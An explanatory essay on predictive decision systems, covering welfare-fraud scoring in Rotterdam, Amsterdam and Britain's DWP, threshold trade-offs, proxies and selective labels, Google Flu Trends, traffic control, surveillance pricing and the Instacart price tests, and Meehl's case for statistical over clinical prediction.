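# Predictive AI systems in everyday decisions, and the problem of overseeing them

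## What a predictive decision system is

A predictive decision system estimates a future or unknown outcome from data, and an organisation uses the estimate to make or inform a decision. Lenders use such systems to judge who will repay, hospitals to spot patients with a dangerous infection, colleges to find students likely to drop out, and benefit agencies to choose which claims to check for fraud. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) includes everything from a simple regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, to a large language model. The paper cites a 2019 count that found more than 60% of Americans lived in places where judges consulted a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

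Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that some systems predict well on their training data but still fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or job prospects, because much happens between the prediction and the outcome. The selection of benefit claims for a fraud check illustrates what happens in between.

### From past records to a decision

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and has staff to investigate only some of them. To build a model, it must choose a target, the outcome the model will predict. The agency wants to predict fraud, but training requires recorded outcomes, so it takes old claims that investigators have already examined and notes whether they found fraud in each. These notes are the labels. Training adjusts a formula until its output, computed from the other facts in the old claims, matches the labels as closely as possible.

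The formula can be large. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model of this kind from 2017 to 2021, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a copy. The model had 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' remarks on a person's appearance. It used these inputs in 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Each tree corrected for the errors of the ones before it, and their combined result was a number between 0 and 1.

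That number is the score. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. Claims above it go to an investigator, and the rest go through. In Rotterdam, the action investigators then took ranged from checking bank statements to a home visit in which they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the same chain on a national scale. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and DWP paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official public record of the system, the model is trained on the outcomes of past advances and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that a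 model sent the case.

Prediction and decision are separate parts of these systems, though people often confuse them. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that a prediction has no effect on anyone until a decision rule attaches a consequence to it. In their example, a bank's loan decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy as well as the chance of repayment. Similarly, a fraud score of 0.3 could lead to a phone call, a home visit or no action, depending on the decision rule.

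### Where to put the threshold

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of those, or 160, and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 honest ones, or 980. It therefore flags 1,140 claims, of which 14% are fraudulent, so about six in seven of the people investigated have done nothing wrong.

The model still does seven times better than chance, since picking claims at random would find fraud 2% of the time. But honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate on honest claims produces many false flags. Real checks can have low yields too. Only 21% of DWP's targeted reviews of Universal Credit claims turn up a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group whose findings appear in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

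The agency can change the 14% by moving the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold catches half the fraud and flags 2% of honest claims, while a lower one catches 95% of the fraud and flags 20% of honest claims.

| Threshold | Frauds caught (of 200) | Honest claims flagged | Total flagged | Fraudulent share of flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 196 | 296 | 34% |
| Middle | 160 | 980 | 1,140 | 14% |
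| Low | 190 | 1,960 | 2,150 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 60 more frauds and puts 784 more honest people under investigation, about 13 for each additional fraud. Lowering it again, from middle to low, puts about 33 more honest people under investigation for each additional fraud. Whether 33 is too many depends on how bad an investigation is for an honest claimant, how much a fraud costs the public, and how to weigh the two. The model is the same in all three rows, and the data alone can't determine which threshold to choose.

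The threshold for flagging a claim depends on a value judgement. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *b* the worth of catching a fraud, and *c* the harm of investigating an honest person. Flagging the claim does more good than harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If catching a fraud is worth nine times the harm of a wrongful investigation, the threshold should be 0.1; if the two are equal, it should be 0.5. The model can supply *p*, but someone has to choose *b* and *c*. Scantamburlo and colleagues use decision theory to reach the same division of labour. They conclude that a decision-maker needs a calibrated score from the model, meaning that about 30% of the claims scored 0.3 really are fraudulent, and that adding a fairness requirement changes the decision rule but not the score.

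Agencies do not always make this choice openly. Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by score and drew its investigations from the top 10%, on average about 1,000 people. A cut-off like this follows from how many cases the city wants to investigate. It still implies a trade-off between catching fraud and troubling honest people, but nobody has written that trade-off down.

A predictive system's errors can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tested whether it treated groups alike. Lighthouse Reports found that, among applicants who did not merit investigation, the original version wrongly flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 40% of the Dutch were flagged by mistake, compared with 33% of those without Dutch nationality. Both comparisons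 are correct, so which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. The city made a defensible moral choice to use a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, on the ground that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### Proxies, missing outcomes and a changing world

The worked example took for granted that the agency knows which claims are fraudulent. It usually knows something less.

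A target is a proxy when it stands in for what the decision-maker cares about, as when police use arrests to stand in for crimes. Fraud models use many proxies. DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the advance, so it measures fraud by the employee's opinion. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered unintentional breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. Amsterdam's target was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A model that learns from such labels is to some degree imitating the caseworkers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this can make human judgement look more objective than it is.

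The chapter also distinguishes a bad proxy from a bad goal. An American health system used an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients cost less than other equally sick patients because of disparities in who seeks and gets care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual explanation is that the designers wanted to measure need and chose the wrong proxy, which a better dataset could fix. But the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. In that case the target matched the goal, and the objection is to the goal itself, which a better dataset would not change.

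Selective labels are a different gap, which arises because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. When a lender refuses a borrower, no one learns whether that borrower would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the problem to evaluating a new system with data from the decision process it is meant to improve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a lender who learns whether borrowers repay only if their scores clear a threshold, so the threshold also determines what data the lender will have for its next model. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, note that figures computed only from observed outcomes can overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges kept in jail would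 not have reoffended.

In the fraud example, the agency investigates 1,140 claims and finds 160 frauds. It does not learn about the 40 frauds among the 8,860 claims it let through, so it cannot calculate the 80% catch rate given at the start of the example. To estimate that rate, it would have to investigate some claims that look fine. A random 1,000 of them would include four or five frauds, so the agency would investigate about 995 honest people only to measure the rate.

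DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests "in equal proportions" and finds the model 2.9 times as effective as that comparison group. Presumably this means that DWP drew the same fraction of each kind or reweighted the result, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half the group were flagged cases. Either way, the sample has not established how much fraud there is. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to Parliament, Schofield, then the department's most senior official, concedes that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics. The estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million.

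Drift is the loss of accuracy when the world changes after training. For example, a model trained on last year's scams misses this year's. A fall in the amount of fraud also makes the model's flags less reliable, even if its error rates stay the same. If only 50 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the model would catch 40 frauds and flag 995 honest claims, and the fraudulent share of flagged claims would drop from 14% to 4%. DWP believes that fraud on advances has more than halved, partly because of the model. This would be a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. The department retrains the model when its performance drops significantly.

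A model can also be wrong for its setting from the first day. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an American pretrial tool built on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds cause too many people to be detained there. Amsterdam had a milder version of this problem, because over half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The city set the threshold at 0.56, and in a live pilot in the summer of 2023 a model meant to reduce investigations mostly increased them. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess, but not the bias against Dutch applicants that appeared at the same time.

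### Prediction, detection and fixed rules

A fraud check, like a program that marks a tumour on a scan, detects an existing condition rather than predicting a future event. A claim is already honest or fraudulent when it arrives, and an investigator with enough time could find out which. A lender's model predicts something that has not happened yet, and no investigation today could reveal whether the borrower will lose a job next spring. Statisticians say "predict" in both cases, which is probably why people confuse the two in public debate.

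The difference between detection and forecasting affects what a safeguard can do. A reviewer can check a suspected fraud before anyone loses money, but can only second-guess a forecast about a loan applicant. If the lender refuses the loan, no one can learn whether the forecast was right. Wang and colleagues oppose "predictive optimization", which they define as making decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future outcomes. However, one of their examples, a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm, looks more like detection.

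Fixed-rule systems have no learned model; people write the rule and software applies it. With some exceptions, Universal Credit claimants may not hold more than £16,000 in savings, and in October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that appear to break eligibility rules of this kind. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* stresses that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. Fixed-rule systems do not drift in the sense above, but they can still go wrong. Programmers can mistranslate the rule, or the form may have no place to record an important fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American system for allocating home carers that asked about foot problems; an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated. Later sections return to fixed-rule systems because they raise the same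 oversight problem, since the person affected has just as much trouble finding out what happened and getting it put right.

### The parties, and what oversight means

The developer builds the model, and the deploying organisation uses it to make decisions. At DWP they are the same body. Rotterdam had help from the consultancy Accenture, and many agencies buy a finished product, often with performance figures that the vendor measured on a different population. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the developer responsible for producing an undistorted estimate and for telling the user what they need to know about its errors. They hold the deploying organisation responsible for the decision and its consequences. The reviewer is the employee who looks at a flagged case and can overrule the flag. The person affected is the claimant, borrower or defendant, who, as Liu, Raji and colleagues put it, "can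 only respond, appeal, or contest". An outside auditor examines the system without belonging to any of these groups, as Lighthouse Reports did in both Dutch cities.

Oversight here means the ability to understand, correct, contest and stop a system. Understanding the fraud check means knowing its target, inputs, threshold and errors. For the advances model, DWP has published the target but withheld the architecture and datasets. Correcting the check means overturning wrong flags and repairing the model that keeps producing them, which different people may have to do. Contesting it means that a claimant can challenge the decision with some prospect of success. At DWP, claimants use the ordinary benefit appeal because there is no separate process for the model.

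To stop using a system, an organization needs both the authority to switch it off and another way to do its work. Caseworkers in Amsterdam had last done the same screening by hand a few months before the city shelved its model in November 2023. Before DWP had its model and other data-driven controls, it required a face-to-face appointment with every Universal Credit claimant who was to receive an advance.

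## How prediction spread from epidemics and traffic to prices and purchases

### Parole tables, credit scores and traffic lights

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for predicting which prisoners would break parole. For 3,000 men whom Illinois had released, he compared 21 facts about each man, such as his offence and work record, with whether he had broken parole. A man scored one point for each fact on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had broken parole, against 76% of those with four or fewer. Burgess calculated these rates from the same men he had used to build the table, so they probably overstate its accuracy. Illinois nevertheless began supplying its parole board with such predictions in the 1930s.

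Lenders took up the same idea after the Second World War. Fair, Isaac, a company founded in California in 1956, sold them scorecards that added up points for facts about an applicant. In 1989 it launched the general-purpose FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. The score draws on credit bureaus' repayment records, so a lender could now score someone it had never dealt with. By the mid-1990s, American mortgage lenders had software that combined such scores with other facts and returned a recommendation within minutes.

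Meanwhile, traffic engineers were using predictions to control traffic lights automatically. SCOOT, which a British government laboratory developed in the 1970s, uses detectors in the road to count vehicles well before they reach a junction and predicts the queue at the stop line. Shortly before each scheduled light change, it compares making the change a few seconds early, on time or a few seconds late, and picks the option with the least predicted delay. SCATS, developed in Sydney in the same decade, measures how fully traffic uses each green light and adjusts the next ones. In the British laboratory's own trials, delays were about 12% lower with SCOOT than with good fixed timings.

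Few of these early systems both made predictions about individuals and acted on them automatically. Parole and credit scores rated a named person, but an official usually read them before making a decision. Traffic signals acted without human review, but they controlled queues of anonymous cars. Many of the consumer systems described below score an individual and act on the score immediately, often without the person noticing.

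### Google Flu Trends

Flu Trends forecast flu in populations, and for a few years it was the standard example of what large amounts of data could do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu partly by asking a network of doctors what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms, and its reports come out one to two weeks late. Google's engineers thought people with flu would search for information about it straight away, and counting those searches could fill the gap.

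Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they chose the searches. They started with the 50 million most common queries in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches in each week and place. They then fitted a one-variable formula:

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*) + ε

Here *P* is the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches, and logit means the logarithm of the odds. The two β values are fitted to the data, and ε is the error. The researchers fitted a separate model for each query in each of nine regions, 450 million in all, and ranked the queries by how well they tracked the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting.

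The software ranked queries without any information about which ones related to flu, yet the top queries concerned flu complications, cold remedies, symptoms and similar topics. The team added queries from the top of the list until the fit stopped improving, at 45 queries. Searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season, appeared further down the list, and the fit dropped sharply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

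The model's estimates were available one to two weeks before the CDC's figures and had an average correlation of 0.97 with them on 42 weeks of data the team had set aside. Ginsberg and colleagues did not propose replacing the CDC's system. They warned that healthy people might search in a panic during a pandemic, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert.

Google Flu Trends had its first big failure in 2009, when it missed the H1N1 pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season. The likely reason is overfitting, which means that a model has learned coincidences in its training data. Google had compared 50 million search queries with only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they also peak in winter, so the model was detecting winter as well as flu.

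Google revised the model that year, and its estimates then began to run too high. They exceeded the CDC's figure by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double it at one point the following winter. From August 2011 to September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

Changes to Google's search engine probably contributed more to the errors than the alarming news coverage that many people blamed. That coverage, in the winter of 2012–13, would have prompted healthy people to search for flu, but it can't explain errors that had started more than a year before. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead more people to search for flu without any more of them having it. This is an awkward kind of drift, because the company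 running the model was also changing the behaviour that the model measured.

A much simpler method did better than Flu Trends. Projecting the CDC's late reports forward, with an adjustment for the time of year, gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The searches did contain useful information, but Google should have added them to the official data instead of using them as a replacement.

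Google later accepted this. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) explained that the company had retrained the original model only once a year and had not used CDC data during the season. The new version used that data during the season, and it ran publicly for one season. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop publishing estimates and give the search data to the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. It told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that the decision did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data.

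Anyone could check how accurate Flu Trends was, an advantage that most systems in this field lack. The CDC kept counting doctor visits regardless of what Google predicted, and its figures came out two weeks later.

### Disease forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The CDC now collects predictions from many teams and scores them all. It has run its FluSight challenge every year since 2013, except for one season during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. FluSight teams predict future flu activity, whereas Flu Trends estimated current levels. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the 2024–25 season, when teams predicted hospital admissions one, two and three weeks ahead in 53 places. For each prediction they gave 23 percentiles, from a number that admissions would almost certainly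 exceed to one that they would almost certainly stay below, so a team that made every prediction submitted 3,657 numbers a week.

The percentiles let the CDC check how confident a team was as well as how close its forecast came. The usual measure is the weighted interval score, where lower is better. It penalises a forecast for giving a wide range, and penalises it more when the true figure falls outside that range. The CDC combines the forecasts of about 30 teams into a single ensemble. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to improve accuracy.

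A forecasting system can do poorly when its predictions are made before the outcome is known and scored in public. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts the rest of a flu season using a technique for filling in missing parts of pictures. In 2023–24 it came 24th of 27 on the weighted interval score, and its 90% ranges contained the true figure only 72% of the time. After its developers refined the training data and the method, it was among the top models in 2024–25.

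AI systems can now write such models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program that generated and tested code for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, choosing a model for each period based on the previous six weeks. Its average score over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, the existing benchmark (lower is better). The CDC was still publishing flu forecasts in spring 2026. Its *Flu forecasting* page (2026) gives predictions of hospital admissions and emergency visits, which the agency evaluates at the end of each season.

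### From phone locations to routes

Traffic prediction also began with crowds. A phone with a navigation app open can send its location every few seconds. Software matches these locations to stretches of road and calculates the current speed on each stretch. But a driver who will reach a bridge in half an hour needs to know how fast traffic will be moving then. So the model combines live speeds with the usual pattern for that road at that hour and day of the week, and predicts a travel time for each stretch at the moment the driver should reach it. The software then searches the map for the route whose stretches add up to the shortest total time.

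Traffic jams spread from one stretch of road to the next, which is hard to capture if a model treats each stretch separately. In 2021 researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a model for Google Maps that groups neighbouring stretches and passes information between connected ones. They reported that it cut the number of badly wrong arrival-time predictions by more than 40% in some cities, including Sydney, compared with the model it replaced.

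A route on a screen is still advice. The driver can see it, knows roughly what it's for, and finds out within the hour whether the predicted time was right. (What happens when thousands of drivers get the same advice is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

Cities have begun to use the same data to time traffic lights. Google's Green Light project uses driving patterns from Maps to recommend better signal timings for a junction to the city's engineers, who decide whether to apply them. In October 2023, when the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google said its own early figures indicated a potential for, at best, 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions at junctions.

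Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and controls the lights itself. At each junction, the software predicts when approaching vehicles will arrive, plans green times to clear them, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming their way. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, test drives were about 25% faster with Surtrac than before it, with about 40% less time spent waiting. Here too the developers did the measuring, and a small pilot is weak evidence for what a whole city would gain.

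### Feeds, insurance and hiring

Online shops and video sites applied prediction to individual customers. In the late 1990s Amazon began recommending products based on which items the same people tended to buy. Later systems predict what a particular person will do next. In 2016 engineers at YouTube described a system in which one model cut millions of videos down to a few hundred that a user might like, and another ranked those by how long the user would probably watch. The system used watch time as a proxy for satisfaction.

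A site ranks the items in a feed every time someone opens the page, and the ranking determines what they see without anyone reviewing it first. Each of these decisions is trivial compared with a parole hearing, which is presumably why the lack of review attracted little notice at first. Users at least know they are seeing recommendations, even if they don't know why the site chose those items.

Scoring also spread to more consequential decisions. American car insurers began using credit records in the 1990s to predict who would make a claim, and some now also offer policies priced partly on braking and mileage, as recorded by a device or phone app. Employers bought software to sort job applications. The simplest kind uses a fixed rule, searching CVs for required words. Other products learn from the records of past applicants or current staff and score new candidates by how closely they resemble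 people the employer hired or rated highly. An applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether a person read the application.

### How surveillance pricing works

Surveillance pricing means using personal data to set a price for a particular consumer or group. Companies usually call it personalised pricing. In dynamic pricing, by contrast, the price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). A taxi fare that rises for everybody in the rain is dynamic, and it is also personalised if it rises more for people the company expects to pay more.

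The best account of how pricing tools work comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools and advice to explain their products, and in January 2025 its staff published what they had learned from six of the companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey.

The process starts with a shop's records of what a customer has bought. The shop's website can also record location, device, language settings, how far down a page someone scrolls and what they leave in the basket without buying. The shop may add information from loyalty schemes or data brokers. Software merges these records into a profile tied to an email address or to a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. Each visit adds to the profile, and what someone does at a store kiosk can affect the offers they see in an app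 weeks later.

The software uses the profile to place the shopper in a segment or to estimate something about them directly, such as how likely they are to buy within a month or how sensitive they are to price. It might treat sorting products from lowest to highest price as a sign of a tight budget. It might take choosing fast delivery for baby formula as a sign of a rushed parent who won't object to paying a few dollars more.

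In the last step, the shop makes an offer, which can be a different price, a coupon sent only to some people, or search results with more expensive products at the top. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy infers that its regular customers will buy anyway, so it sends a discount only to occasional buyers it might lose.

To see why that pays, suppose a product costs the shop $6, and a model estimates how likely each of two shoppers is to buy it at $10 and at $12. The expected profit is the margin multiplied by the chance of a sale.

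| Shopper | Chance of buying at $10 | Expected profit at $10 | Chance of buying at $12 | Expected profit at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 60% | $2.40 | 54% | $3.24 |
| Occasional | 50% | $2.00 | 20% | $1.20 |

If the shop charges both shoppers the same price, it makes $4.40 at $10 and $4.44 at $12, so the choice barely matters. If it lists the product at $12 and sends the occasional shopper a $2 coupon, it makes $5.24, or 18% more than the best single price. Whether anybody loses depends on what the shop would have charged otherwise. Compared with $12 for everyone, the occasional shopper gains and the regular shopper is no worse off. Compared with $10 for everyone, the regular shopper pays $2 more because of their loyalty.

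If the sellers of these tools are right, real gains are smaller. Several told the FTC that their products raise revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that they raise margins by 1–4%. These are sales claims, and they cover tools that set prices for whole stores as well as tools that target individuals.

It is much less clear how often shops charge individuals different prices. The FTC staff found that the companies had at least 250 clients between them, but that figure covers customers for a range of pricing and marketing tools. The published examples are all hypothetical to protect trade secrets, according to the FTC's press release. The commission voted 3–2 to release them. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) accuses the majority of rushing out material from a couple of months of documents so that it could issue a press release before the change of president.

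Under Ferguson, who now chairs it, the FTC has sought information directly from sellers. On October 28, 2026, it voted 2–0 to demand information from nine companies, according to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026). They include airlines, ride-hailing firms and big retailers, and the questions cover workers' pay as well as customers' prices. Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026) reports denials from several of them. Delta said it had never used or tested individual fares based on personal data. Target's denial was narrower. It said it did not use personal information to *raise* prices, which leaves room for personal discounts. As the $12 list price and $2 coupon show, the same price difference can be called a discount or an increase, depending on which price the shop treats as its starting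 point.

Saunders told Marketplace that the practice was not yet widespread among mainstream retailers but was becoming more common. He said shoppers can hardly detect it because they can't see the prices in other people's browsers. With paper price tags, they could see that everyone was offered the same price. Several states have restricted the practice.

### The Instacart price tests

In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union compared the prices that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, showed to many people at once. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets at the same time, and then sent in screenshots. The five tests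 covered three Safeway and two Target stores, and for one of them the volunteers sat together in a conference room. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in screenshots complete enough to use.

The volunteers saw different prices for 74% of the products. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average, since a shopper who saw a high price for one item could see a low price for another. Even so, shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices.

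Groundwork Collaborative calculates that the average gap between baskets, 7%, could mean about $1,200 a year for a household of four, based on Instacart's estimate that a family spends $17,424 a year on groceries. The $1,200 is best read as the difference between a family that is always in the most expensive group and one that is always in the cheapest. If the groups change from one test to the next, few families would lose or gain that much.

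The limited evidence suggests that this was not surveillance pricing. The researchers tested whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained who saw which price, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. They could have missed a modest effect, because they had 193 shoppers across five stores and no shopping history for the Safeway tests. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data, but that the makers of packaged goods may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

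Random price tests still matter here because sellers use them to learn how to predict demand. To fill in a table like the one above, a shop has to know how people would respond to prices they didn't see. Because of the problem of selective labels, a shop can't learn this from its ordinary sales records. If it shows different prices to groups that are otherwise alike, it can compare their purchases to measure how sensitive demand is to price. Instacart bought Eversight, the company that made its testing software, in 2022, and its chief executive told investors in 2024 that such tools helped it work out in which categories customers were more sensitive to price. A company that also recorded who bought at which price could use the same tests to learn about people as well as products.

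Instacart advertised that shoppers in its price tests "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Shoppers learned of the tests within weeks of Consumer Reports' findings. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped the tests on December 22, 2025. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that it promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices.

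Consumer Reports then tested Uber and Lyft. *FTC probes data-driven pricing* (2026) reports that on 30 routes, people who checked within minutes of each other got quotes that fell into groups, with a median gap of 42.4% between the cheapest and the most expensive. Both companies say they don't use personal data to set base fares, but acknowledge using it for discounts. Ride prices can change by the minute, so some of that gap may be ordinary dynamic pricing.

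### Software that shops

Most recently, customers have begun to use prediction too, through shopping agents. These AI systems search for products, compare them and, if the user allows it, pay. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users of ChatGPT buy from sellers on the marketplace Etsy without leaving the conversation. Two months later Google introduced a feature that tracks a product's price and offers to buy the product when the price falls to a level the shopper has set.

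A shopping agent has to predict what its user would choose, and the user sees only the result. In 2025, researchers led by Amine Allouah studied how AI models make such choices, using a mock shopping site where the researchers could vary positions, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product on the page or labelling it as sponsored or endorsed changed how often the models bought it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but sellers have a reason to look for cues that influence the current ones.

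Agents could also make personalised prices harder to sustain, since software can repeatedly check the same product from several accounts. They could instead give sellers a fuller profile of shoppers than any cookie does. Katie Thomas, who studies consumer behaviour at the consultancy Kearney, says in Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026) that it is still unclear whether companies or shoppers will end up with the power.

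### How many organisations use them

The best adoption figures are for American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% used predictive models linked to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used the models to predict the course of inpatients' illnesses or their risks. Administrative uses grew fastest, with the share using models for billing rising from 36% to 61% and for scheduling from 51% to 67%.

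Chang and colleagues found predictive models in 86% of hospitals that were part of a larger system and in 37% of independent ones. The figure was 90% among customers of the leading supplier of health records software and 50% among customers of other suppliers. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 80% had some from their records supplier, so many probably acquired prediction as a feature of software they already used.

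Other sectors have rougher numbers, mostly for AI of any kind:

- **Insurers.** In a 2025 survey by US state insurance regulators, 84% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning.
- **Lenders.** The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75% of the financial firms they surveyed used AI. Some 55% of the uses involved a degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.
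- **Employers.** The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, reported that 43% of organisations used AI in personnel work in 2025, up from 26% in 2024.
- **Public bodies.** Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes.
- **Retailers and other sellers.** In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, which Associated Press reports, 28% said they used AI software to optimise prices in real time. This doesn't tell us how many used personal data to do it.

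These percentages depend a good deal on who is asking and what they count. A market-research survey of 120 American health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), found that 59% used at least one AI application in 2025 and 75% in 2026. The 2025 figure covers any kind of AI, yet it is lower than the reported share of hospitals with predictive AI the year before. The surveys cover different organisations, and some executives probably don't think of a risk score inside their records software as AI. Counting organisations also doesn't show how many decisions each one makes this way, since a bank that scores every applicant and a council with one pilot project both count as one.

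## The case for using predictions more widely

In the 1920s, Ernest Burgess compared his parole table with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). When the psychiatrists expected a man to comply with parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected him to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. The table, with a cut-off of ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted compliance and 51% when it predicted a violation. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

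People who want organisations to use predictions in more decisions accept that predictions are often wrong. They argue that the people who now make those decisions are wrong more often, and that human mistakes are harder to find and fix.

### Formulas against specialists

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the argument its classic form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a specialist or a formula is right more often when both receive the same facts about a person and must choose between a few possible outcomes. The facts can include an interviewer's impressions, because Meehl was comparing only how well each combines facts once someone has recorded them.

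Meehl reviewed Burgess's study and about a dozen others, and found that the formula seldom did worse than the specialists. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the specialists were clearly ahead in less than 6%. So there is stronger evidence that formulas rarely do worse than specialists than that they usually do better. When the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper. Meehl also hoped that formulas would simplify clinicians' work, though he thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

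One objection to relying on a formula is that a specialist can notice something it leaves out. Meehl gave the best-known example. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday will expect him to stay at home. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes spot such things, but he argued that statistics should always decide whether to trust them. He wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if the table does better.

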